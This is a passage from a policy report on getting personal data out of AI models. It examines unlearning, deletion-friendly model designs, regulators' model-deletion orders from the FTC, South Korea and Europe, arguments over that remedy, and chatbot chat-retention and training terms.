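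If a law requires removal, suppression doesn't satisfy it, because the data still influences the weights. But removing the data may not keep the information out of the model's output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training set includes people's own photographs of him.

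It is also hard to decide what a deletion request covers. If Joan asked a company to remove her photographs, it would have to decide whether to delete a family picture that includes her sister, or a street scene with Joan in the background. Keeping these pictures would leave some of her data in place, but deleting them would also remove other people's data. No algorithm can make this choice, because it depends on what the law is meant to protect.

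Some researchers see the same problems but are more hopeful about unlearning. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) argues that unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers solve the technical problems and policymakers clarify the rules. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad) treats unlearning as a partial remedy to combine with collecting less data and proper oversight. It proposes targeted unlearning for smaller violations and deletion of the whole model for the worst. It also suggests that companies use exact methods for legally important requests and filters for everyday safety.

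Bogen and colleagues also expect unlearning to have limited uses, so these replies do not refute them. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as good enough. An unlearning method that survived compression, further training and determined questioning might satisfy the EDPB's anonymity test for Joan's number, even if the model's weights differed from those of a retrained model. Nobody has yet shown that a method can do this for real people's data in a leading model. Until someone does, a company that has only added a filter should tell Joan so, and not that it has deleted her data.

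### Building models that make removal easier

Some developers design their models to make deletion easier. A simple way is to train first on text that is unlikely to attract deletion requests, save the weights, and then train on riskier material such as forum posts. When a request arrives, the developer can go back to the saved weights and repeat only the later stage, without the deleted text. This uses SISA's slices without splitting the model, but it works only if the developer knows in advance which text is risky.

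FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners published in 2025, stores different datasets in different parts of the model. Each data owner trains a module on its own text, starting from a shared model trained only on public data. The modules then work together without joint training, and an operator can switch one off without retraining the others. In the developers' tests, adding the modules improved on the shared public model by an average of 41%. The largest version has 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion at a time, so it takes more computing power to run than the public model alone.

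If Joan's forum had supplied a module, the forum could withdraw all its posts at once. To remove only hers, it would have to retrain the module, which takes much less computation than retraining everything. Neither step would help if the shared model had already learned her post from a public web crawl. Another experimental design, the Limited Memory Language Model, keeps facts in an external database, where an operator could delete a single entry. Like the modular design, it has to be adopted from the start.

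During training, differential privacy caps each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise. The guarantee has two parameters, *ε* and *δ*. For any result, such as the model printing Joan's number, the probability when her record is in the training data is at most *e*^*ε* times the probability when it is not, plus *δ*. Bourtoule and colleagues object that this is not unlearning, because every record may still have some influence. Setting both parameters to zero would remove that influence, but the model would learn nothing.

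Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a language model with a billion weights that trained this way from the beginning. Its guarantee uses *ε* = 2 and *δ* = 1.1 in ten billion, and treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Suppose a model that never saw Joan's ten-digit number would guess it once in ten billion attempts. The guarantee then sets these limits on the chance that VaultGemma would print the number in response to a given prompt, depending on how many sequences contain it:

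| Sequences with her number | Highest possible chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chances may be much lower. When Google's researchers prompted VaultGemma with passages from its training data, they detected no memorized text. The guarantee would protect Joan very well if each of the three pages appeared once, but it would give her no assurance if the training set held forty captures of the forum page, so developers also need to remove repeated copies.

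Differential privacy greatly reduces a model's quality. Google said VaultGemma was roughly as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier, which few companies would accept for a leading chatbot. A developer could limit the loss by using differential privacy only for the most personal material, such as chat logs, and ordinary training for the rest. This would protect Joan only if the developer recognised her forum post as personal and kept every copy of it out of the data used for ordinary training.

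## What have regulators and courts made companies delete?

A company can delete a whole model by erasing the files that hold its weights, which is much easier than removing one person's data from it. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has required companies to delete models in at least ten orders. South Korea's privacy regulator has also required this. The known cases all involve specialised models, such as facial recognition systems, rather than the large general-purpose language models that might have learned someone's phone number.

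Some deletion orders cover only raw data, such as photographs or voice recordings. Others also cover derived data, such as face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from photographs to recognise the same face elsewhere. A company that deletes a photograph but keeps the embedding can still recognise the person. The broadest orders also cover any model the company trained on the data.

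### How the FTC began ordering model deletion

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, as well as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Most of its privacy cases end in a settlement that becomes a binding order, without a court deciding whether the allegations are true.

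Before 2019, these settlements typically dealt with money, data and future conduct. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google would keep the benefit of an algorithm trained on the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies the FTC's November 2019 order against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica as the first to require model deletion. The firm had used an app to collect Facebook users' personal information after telling them it would not take anything that identified them. It had to delete the data and any work product derived even partly from the data, "including any algorithms or equations".

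This first order had little practical effect on the company, which had already shut down and was in bankruptcy, as the law firm Seyfarth noted at the time. But the FTC also reached settlements that required Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it, according to the agency's opinion in the case. The company also had to identify everyone it had shared the data with, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*. Without that list, a regulator cannot know how many other companies may have trained models on the same profiles.

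Everalbum, the next company to receive such an order, was still in business. Its app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos and grouped the photos by face. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and gave them no way to turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos and videos, the face embeddings it had made without users' consent, and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

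The third case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that belonged to WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo and WW had collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept it longer than necessary. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*. They also had to destroy any models trained on the data, and the data itself unless parents now gave consent.

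The Kurbo order, which a court approved in March 2022, also set a retention limit. According to the FTC, the companies may not keep data from a child under 13 for more than a year after the child last uses the app. The order required the companies to delete existing models, and the retention limit restricts how much old data will be available to train later ones.

The FTC had another reason to use this remedy more often after 2021. That year, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that the agency could not use one of its main legal powers to make companies hand over past profits. Kaminski's 2025 review for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, suggests that Chopra and another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, may have been building a replacement for the powers the agency was losing. The Cambridge Analytica order came before the ruling, so the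 ruling explains the remedy's later spread better than its origin.

### Two Amazon cases with different results

In 2023, the FTC settled two cases against Amazon businesses. One was against Ring, which makes home security cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had given employees and contractors access to customers' private videos, including footage from bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had to delete older recordings and face embeddings, as well as models developed from staff's review and annotation of the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible".

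Deleting a model seems always technically feasible, since a company can erase the file. The exception for technical infeasibility may have been meant for work that Ring had merged into other products. If an order against a language model developer contained the same words, the developer might argue that it could not separate the unlawful data from everything else the model had learned. The strength of that argument would depend on whether the order required the developer to delete the model or only the data's influence on it.

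The other case involved Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings to improve its speech recognition and had misled parents who asked it to delete them. Amazon had to delete children's data, location data and other voice recordings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*. But Wilf-Townsend points out that Amazon did not have to delete any model it had already trained on the recordings. The order prohibited Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models.

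Under the Alexa settlement, Amazon could keep using its existing speech model but could not train a new one on the recordings of children's voices. This is almost the opposite of model deletion, though commentators sometimes count the settlement as an example of it. The new model could still inherit what the old one had learned from the recordings if Amazon built it on the old model's weights.

The FTC has been more willing to order the deletion of minor models than of those on which a major product depends, and the Alexa case fits this pattern. In 2019, it did not make Google delete YouTube's algorithm or Facebook give up face recognition technology. The companies that had to delete models included a bankrupt consultancy and the owners of a photo app and a children's diet programme. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Ring also had to delete models and belongs to one of the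 world's largest companies.

### Rite Aid and the data brokers

Later orders extended the remedy beyond unlawfully collected data. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, the system matched a Black woman with a picture of someone staff had described as a white woman with blonde hair, and another false match led an employee to search a child. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the system unfairly, without taking reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes, but did not allege that it had collected its pictures unlawfully.

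The February 2024 order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The company had to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the photos and videos to do the same. Those companies had not agreed to the settlement, so it is unclear what the FTC could do if they refused.

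Rite Aid's face recognition technology came from outside vendors. If a vendor had trained its model on other people's faces, the order did not cover that model, even though the model had produced the false matches, so other stores could keep using it.

The FTC used similar wording in 2024 and January 2025 against the security software company Avast, which had sold people's browsing data, and against three companies that traded in location data: X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. X-Mode had to delete "data products", which included derived data as well as models. Brokers' most revealing information is often what they infer from raw data. If a broker had bought records placing Joan's phone at a gastroenterology clinic and listed her as a likely Crohn's patient, an order to delete only the raw data would leave her on the list.

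The FTC considered turning its practice into a formal rule. In a 2022 notice, it asked for comments on regulations that would stop companies from profiting from unlawful data practices in automated systems. Under such a rule, companies would have known in advance when they could be ordered to delete a model, but the agency still decides case by case.

### Who checks that a model is gone

A company can easily copy a model before deleting it, so a regulator has to trust the company or inspect its systems. The Kurbo order relied on a sworn statement from the companies, which had 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm this to the FTC in writing, "under penalty of perjury", according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

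A false statement under oath is a crime, so executives have good reason to search carefully. But the statement is only as reliable as the company's records. If an engineer had trained a test model on children's data three years earlier and saved it under an uninformative name, the person who signed might not know it existed. The FTC has not published any independent inspection showing that the models in these cases were deleted.

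To verify deletion, a regulator would need more than a signed statement from the company. It could require the company to list every training run that used the data, where it stored the resulting weights, and which customers received a copy. It could also test the company's remaining models for signs of the deleted data, although today's membership tests rarely detect a single record.

### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

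A 2026 case shows how a model can be deleted without a deletion order. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked for data from the dating site OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with their location and other information, and put no contractual limits on how it could use them. OkCupid's privacy policy at the time promised not to share personal information except with certain kinds of partner, and Clarifai was not one of them.

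The FTC began to investigate after The New York Times reported on the photos in 2019. It alleged that OkCupid and its parent group, Match, tried to conceal what had happened and obstruct the investigation. On 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement that prohibits both companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete personal data. The terms last 20 years but omit the broader duties found in many earlier orders, such as running a privacy programme, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

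The OkCupid settlement does not require anyone to delete anything. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, confirm this and report that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either. On the day the OkCupid settlement was announced, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He also said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC has not formally given up model deletion, but its recent settlements suggest that the agency will order it less often.

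Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* and PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) both rely on Reuters, which had seen the certification. Trahan welcomed the news but said the FTC should not have settled for less.

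Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, so the deletion appears to have been voluntary. Pressure from the investigation and from Trahan's office probably contributed. The evidence is weaker for the models than for the photos, because the certification that Reuters saw concerned the photos, while the claim about the models comes from what Clarifai told a politician's office. No outside expert is known to have checked either claim.

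The deletion also came almost twelve years after Clarifai received the pictures. The company said it had not shared the data with third parties, but this leaves open whether a customer received a model trained on the data or whether Clarifai used an early model to build a later one. The Next Web reports that Clarifai did not say how long the models had been in use.

Joan could be in the same position as OkCupid's users. If her forum had promised to keep posts private and then gave them to an AI company, the FTC could act against the forum for breaking its promise. A settlement like OkCupid's would bar the forum from misleading people again, but it would not affect the AI company's training set or models. If the AI company had instead scraped her post from the open web without making any promises, the FTC would find it harder to argue that someone had deceived her.

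### South Korea's order to Alipay

South Korea's privacy regulator reached a different result in a case with similar facts. In January 2025, it fined Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, for sending data on about 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without the users' consent. To support payments to Apple, Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely each user was to have enough money in their account. The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

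In both cases, a consumer business passed its users' data to another company, which trained a model on it. South Korea's regulator acted against the company that held the model. The FTC acted only against the company that had supplied the data, so what happened to the model depended on Clarifai. Whether a deletion order covers a model can therefore depend on which company the regulator pursues.

The scoring model was also a good candidate for deletion. It was meant to assess the people whose data Kakao Pay had sent without permission, so the unlawful data was central to it. Deciding whether to delete a chatbot trained on trillions of words would be much harder.

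### Europe's cases against Grok, OpenAI and Clearview

European regulators have often tried to stop companies from using data but have rarely acted against the models themselves. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024, it took the social network X to the Irish High Court for using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X committed to stop using personal data from posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator ended the case in September, when X agreed to make the commitment permanent.

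X's undertaking resembles the Alexa order. It kept three months of Europeans' posts out of later training but did not require X to withdraw Grok. It also did not settle whether X had trained Grok lawfully, and the regulator opened a broader inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 after finding, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign, but did not make it delete a model. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

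Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells a search engine that police use to identify people. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in their countries. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has refused to cooperate, arguing that European law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in Europe.

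France's regulator gave Clearview two months to comply and fined it a further €5.2 million in 2023 after receiving no evidence that it had. In Britain, Clearview persuaded a tribunal to overturn a £7.5 million fine, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator had been entitled to act. Europeans have no good reason to assume that their faces are gone from Clearview's database. Clarifai's statement, though unverified, is fairly strong evidence by comparison.

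To delete its photos of everyone in France, Clearview would also have to know which of its billions of faces belong to people there, and a photograph from a social network often doesn't show where someone lives. Many other scrapers would have the same practical problem.

### The cases side by side

The table first lists cases in which a company deleted models or was required to delete them. For settlements, the violation listed is the one the regulator alleged.

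| Case | Date | Violation | What had to go | Public evidence of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (US) | November 2019 | Misled Facebook users about collecting identifiable data | Data and derived algorithms | None; the firm was bankrupt |
| Everalbum (US) | May 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Photos, face embeddings and models | None |
| WW and Kurbo (US) | March 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | Data and models | The order required a sworn statement from the companies |
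| Edmodo, an education platform (US) | June 2023 | Collected children's data without parental consent | Data and models | None |
| Ring (US) | June 2023 | Gave staff and contractors access to private videos | Recordings, face embeddings and, if feasible, models | None |
| Rite Aid (US) | February 2024 | Used face recognition unfairly | Pictures, derived data and models | None |
| X-Mode, Avast, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics (US) | April 2024 to January 2025 | Sold or used location or browsing data unlawfully | Data and products derived from it | None |
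| Alipay (South Korea) | January 2025 | Received Kakao Pay users' data without their consent | The scoring model | None |
| Clarifai (US) | April 2026 | None alleged | Photos and models, without an order | The company's own statements |
| Alexa (US) | July 2023 | Kept children's recordings and misled parents | Recordings, which Amazon also may not use for new models | None |
| Clearview AI (several European countries) | 2022 to 2024 | Scraped faces without a legal basis | Data about residents | None; France penalised it for not showing compliance |
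| X and Grok (Ireland) | August and September 2024 | Trained on Europeans' posts without adequate safeguards | No model; X must not use three months of posts | X's undertaking to the court |
| OpenAI (Italy) | December 2024 | Trained without a proper legal basis | Nothing; a court later annulled the fine | Not applicable |
| OkCupid and Match (US) | March 2026 | Shared photos despite promising not to | Nothing | Not applicable |

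### Why no large language model is on the list

Regulators can probably order the deletion of a large language model. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a national regulator may order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if less drastic measures are not enough. The EU's AI Act also lets authorities order companies to withdraw or recall AI systems. In the United States, copyright law lets courts order the destruction of articles that could be used to make unlawful copies.

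The New York Times relied on that provision when it sued OpenAI in December 2023, asking the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its articles. The State of Texas also asked for model deletion when it sued Meta over biometric data. But litigation can also prevent deletion. In the Times case, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs as evidence.

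Other copyright cases have ended without a company deleting a model. When Anthropic settled with book authors in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books, but not its models.

The FTC's cases were simpler than a case against a leading chatbot would be. Most concerned data from one app or company, so the FTC could tell which models had been trained on it. A language model learns from millions of websites, and millions of people may depend on it by the time a regulator finishes investigating. Deleting the model would affect those people as well as the developer.

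Regulators dealing with developers of such models have therefore tended to negotiate. In October 2026, the UK's ICO obtained commitments from ten AI developers and said that current training methods strain the law. Commitments can improve how a company collects data for its next model and responds to people's requests, and the company can make them without a long dispute over whether it broke the law. But they do not remove anything from the weights of a model already in use unless the company also agrees to retrain or delete it.

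### The case for deleting models

Slaughter, who promoted the remedy at the FTC, argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. Slaughter's main aim was to convince companies that collecting data illegally to train AI was "Not worth it". An order to delete only the data would not deter them, because by the time a regulator acts, a company may already have trained its model and have little further use for the data.

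Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this argument and adds others. A model can still do harm after the company deletes the data, because it may reproduce personal details it memorized or make inferences about people, including people who were never in the training set. An existing model can also help a company train later ones, so deleting it limits what later models can inherit, a point the Alexa order did not address.

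A large enough fine could deter companies as well as a deletion order does, but few existing laws set fines or damages that high. A fine also doesn't stop a company from using a model that still earns money. And courts struggle to assign a dollar value to a loss of privacy. If a model revealed Joan's diagnosis to her employer, she might find it hard to prove how much she should be paid for the harm, but a deletion order doesn't require that amount.

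### The case against deleting models

Wilf-Townsend objects to the phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model even if the unlawful data made up only a tiny fraction of its training set and contributed nothing to its value. The rule applies whether or not the company knew about the data. He thinks the FTC's cases were plausibly proportionate, but expects the problem to grow as companies train larger models and private plaintiffs ask for the same remedy.

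Joan's 200-token post would make up one part in 75 billion of a training set the size of FineWeb. If a developer had used the post unlawfully, a strict "no bad bytes" rule would still require the developer to destroy a model that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A company facing that threat might also pay far more than a legal claim was worth to avoid any risk of losing its most valuable product.

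Supporters often call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal principle that wrongdoers must give up their gains. Wilf-Townsend objects to the name because disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and is limited to the size of that gain. Neither condition would be met if a developer lost an entire model over one forum post. But as Kaminski explains, the FTC may still be able to order model deletion because of this distinction. *AMG* restricts orders to pay back past profits, while model deletion controls what a company does from now on. By 2025, no court had ruled in a contested case on whether the FTC can order it.

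He proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If the share is small, they could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work, such as further training, unlearning or output filters.

Kaminski doubts the first step. A main advantage of the remedy is that nobody has to calculate the harm, and a test based on value would require a similar calculation. Experiments that train matched models with and without certain records could provide some evidence, but they would be expensive for a leading model. They would also measure how the data changed the model's abilities, not how much money it made.

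The milder remedies also have weaknesses. Filters leave the data in the model's weights, and unlearning can be reversed. A court that chooses one of them should require tests of whether the data can still be extracted, and require them again whenever the company updates the model.

A proportionality test that looked only at Joan's data would never justify deleting a language model, because any one person's data is a negligible part of a large training set. But if the developer had no legal basis for using data from any of the millions of people in the set, a regulator acting for all of them could count their data together, and the combined share might be substantial. The result depends heavily on whether a case concerns one person's post or how the developer collected its data.

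In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee argues that model deletion often fits the harm poorly and that the FTC has combined two different remedies. The first takes away a model because of the data used to build it, as in the Everalbum case. The second resembles a product recall and removes a model because its use hurts people, which is closer to what the FTC wanted in the Rite Aid case.

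A recall requires proof that a product is dangerous, not that anyone behaved badly. Recalls range from a warning label or a repair to taking the product off the market. If a chatbot revealed phone numbers, a regulator could first require a filter, then an updated model, and order the developer to withdraw the model only if both failed.

Lee also objects that deleting a model may have little effect on the company that broke the law while hurting others that did nothing wrong. Several companies usually contribute to an AI system. One may collect the data, another train the model and a third build a product on it. The OkCupid case is a fairly good example. OkCupid broke its own promise, but the models belonged to Clarifai, whose customers may not have known where the photos came from.

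This is a strong argument against automatic deletion, but it doesn't justify leaving such models unchanged. Clarifai bore some responsibility because Zeiler had asked for the photos, and OkCupid's users had no other way to get their faces out of its models. A regulator could have required Clarifai to retrain without the photos by a fixed date, which would have given its customers time to switch.

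Slaughter's argument is strongest when a company knowingly builds a specialised model from data it had no right to use, as the FTC alleged in several of its cases. Wilf-Townsend and Lee are more persuasive about general-purpose models that have many data sources and users. For those, a regulator could borrow from the Alexa order and require the developer to remove the unlawful data from every archive, train the next model from scratch without it, and retire the current model by a set date. Joan would have to rely on a filter only until the new model replaced the current one.

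## Do retention limits keep chats and account data out of training?

Deletion works better for chatbot conversations than for web crawls. When Joan asks a chatbot about her Crohn's medication, one company receives the text, knows which account it came from and decides when to train its next model. It doesn't have to search billions of web pages for her words, and no stranger has downloaded a copy. But the companies' terms let them keep some chats after users delete them, and deleting a chat does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Whether the company may train on her chats at all usually matters more than how long it keeps them.

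### What the main chatbots' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* compared 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive details from chats before training. The companies generally did not train on business customers' chats unless those customers agreed.

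Among the six, only Anthropic had required users to opt in before it trained on their chats. It ended this policy with new terms that also extended retention to five years for anyone who allows training (Anthropic, 2025). Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and, after 8 October 2025, had to make it before they could continue using Claude. The researchers count this as training by default. The new terms cover only new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so a conversation from 2024 is covered if Joan adds a question to it.

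The table compares current terms for personal accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). "De-identified" means the company has removed details such as the user's name.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company trains on chats | Unless the user turns training off | If the user allows it | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
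| Retention with training on | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to five years in training systems, de-identified | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Retention with training off | Until the user deletes the chat | No fixed period before the user deletes the chat | 72 hours |
| Effect of deleting a chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | Anthropic deletes it from storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training | Google removes it from the user's activity |
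| What the company may still keep | Chats it has already de-identified and unlinked from the account | Chats flagged for breaking its rules, for up to two years | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

All three companies can also keep chats for longer if the law requires it.

The 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic begin when Joan deletes the chat. Otherwise, it can stay in her account for years, and only the training setting keeps it out of new models. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so Joan would also have to delete any earlier chats she doesn't want OpenAI to use.

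Even with training off, OpenAI may train on a whole ChatGPT conversation if Joan rates one of the answers with a thumbs up or down. When a user gives Google feedback, it collects up to 24 hours of recent chats along with the feedback and may keep them for three years. Deleting a chat also does not always delete the files uploaded to it. If Joan uploads a hospital letter to ChatGPT and it is saved to her file library, the letter stays there after she deletes the conversation.

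### De-identified copies can outlast the original

Companies remove names from chats to protect users, but this can also mean that a deletion request no longer covers those chats. Once OpenAI has de-identified a chat and unlinked it from Joan's account, deleting the chat does not delete that copy. Google also disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and says this is why deleting account activity does not delete those chats.

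Such copies may still contain private information. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing about chat logs that removing names, contact details and identification numbers does not make a conversation harmless if the user also discusses their finances or immigration status. The same is true of a chat about illness. OpenAI was describing the tool it used for the lawsuit and may prepare training data differently, but any tool that looks mainly for names and numbers will have this weakness.

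Anthropic promises more. It keeps de-identified chats for training but says it won't use a chat to train future models once the user deletes it. It can keep this promise only if it can still link each de-identified copy to the original chat. Under European law, that link would probably make the copy personal data for Anthropic, just as the coded comments in *EDPS v SRB* remained personal data for the organisation that held the key. The link benefits Joan because Anthropic needs it to act on her deletion.

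Joan has less control over what other people type about her. If her sister asks a chatbot how to look after someone with Crohn's disease and gives Joan's full name, the chat belongs to the sister's account. Joan can send an erasure request, but the company would have to find the chat. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only details such as the date remain searchable. To find every chat that mentions a particular name, it would have to decompress and process billions of them.

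The news publishers suing OpenAI argue that it can search its data better than it has claimed. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its training data and logs for copyrighted text. The publishers want to find articles, not people, but a company that can search chats for a paragraph of news could probably also search them for a name like "Joan Pell".

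### Deleting a chat before training starts

Suppose that Joan allows training and has a chat on day 0. The company collects text for a new model on day 60 and then every 180 days. If it keeps chats for 30 days, hers is gone before the first training run. If it keeps them for five years, every run in that period can use it:

| How long the company keeps the chat | Training runs that can use it |
|---|---|
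| 30 days | 0 |
| 18 months | 3 |
| Three years | 6 |
| Five years | 10 |
| Until she deletes it | Every run before then |

The schedule in this example is invented, and the chat kept for 30 days stays out of training partly because of when the first run starts. If that run had started on day 20, it could have included the chat. When a company keeps a chat for *d* days and starts a run every *T* days, the average number of runs that can use it is *d*/*T*. For 30 days and a run every 180 days, there is a one in six chance that a run can use the chat. A company that updated its model every week could use the same chat about four times before deleting it. A short retention period therefore gives less protection as training becomes more frequent.

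If the company keeps chats for five years and Joan deletes hers on day 100, the first training run will already have used it, but the deletion keeps it out of the other nine. Those later models could still learn something from the chat if the company builds them on the first model's weights or trains them on text the first model wrote. Anthropic says that a deleted chat stays in models it has already trained and in training runs that are under way.

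The delay between a user deleting a chat and the company erasing it also matters. If Joan deletes the chat on day 220, it might stay in storage until day 250 and still be available for the training run on day 240. The delay does no harm if the company immediately excludes deleted chats from training. A developer that copies chats into a separate training set must also delete them from that copy, or the retention limit on the original logs will have little effect.

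Unlike a delete button, a limit counted in days works for people who forget about their chats. Gemini's 18-month default deletes chats even for users who never open the settings page, although under the invented schedule three training runs could still use the chat first. Joan would be better protected if the company had to delete chats before collecting its next batch of training text, but then it could not train on them at all.

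The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so a company that openly keeps chats to train future models can argue that it needs them for five years. To challenge that, a regulator would have to ask why the company still needs a chat from 2026 to train a model in 2030, when users will have supplied plenty of newer chats.

### Posts and other account data

Unlike chats, social media posts usually have no retention period, because their authors want them to stay online. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* reports that Meta trains on posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not on private messages. If Joan wrote about her illness on Facebook in 2012 and left the post up, Meta has a reason unrelated to AI to keep it, and could use it in each new training run.

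Microsoft's policy listed data from Bing, its MSN news site and ad interactions as training material. When companies train on data from their other products, a limit on chat logs covers only part of what they hold about a person. Google warns users that deleting their Gemini activity doesn't delete their data in its other services. Joan would have to check each product separately, and might not know which ones supply training data.

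In May 2025, the researchers found no clear way to opt out of chat training at Meta or Amazon. They also listed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping some or all chat data indefinitely. For OpenAI, this is largely up to users, since it keeps saved chats until they delete them. Meta's policy was vaguer and allowed it to keep information as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests.

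### Children under 13

American law sets a firmer limit for young children's data. In 2025, the FTC amended the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now explicitly bars them from keeping a child's personal information indefinitely. They may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which they collected it. They must also publish a written retention policy that gives the purpose, the business need and a time limit for deletion.

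The FTC had already accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings to improve its speech recognition, and the amended rule makes such open-ended storage easier to challenge. In explaining the changes, the agency wrote that a company needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI.

The rule doesn't specify a number of days, so a company could write a long period into its policy and defend it as necessary. But a company that collected a child's question to help with homework would struggle to argue that it needs to keep the question for five years. The rule limits only how long the company holds the data, so a model trained before the deadline keeps whatever it learned from that data.

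It also stops applying when a child turns 13. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that practices for teenagers varied widely in 2025. Microsoft said it did not train on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' data only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not describe any separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' data by default. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account control the training setting. Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not check their age at sign-up, and a company that does not know a user is a child will not apply the limits for children.

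### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

A preservation order, which makes a party to a lawsuit keep evidence, can override a user's request to delete a chat. The best-known example is from the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world give people a right to deletion.

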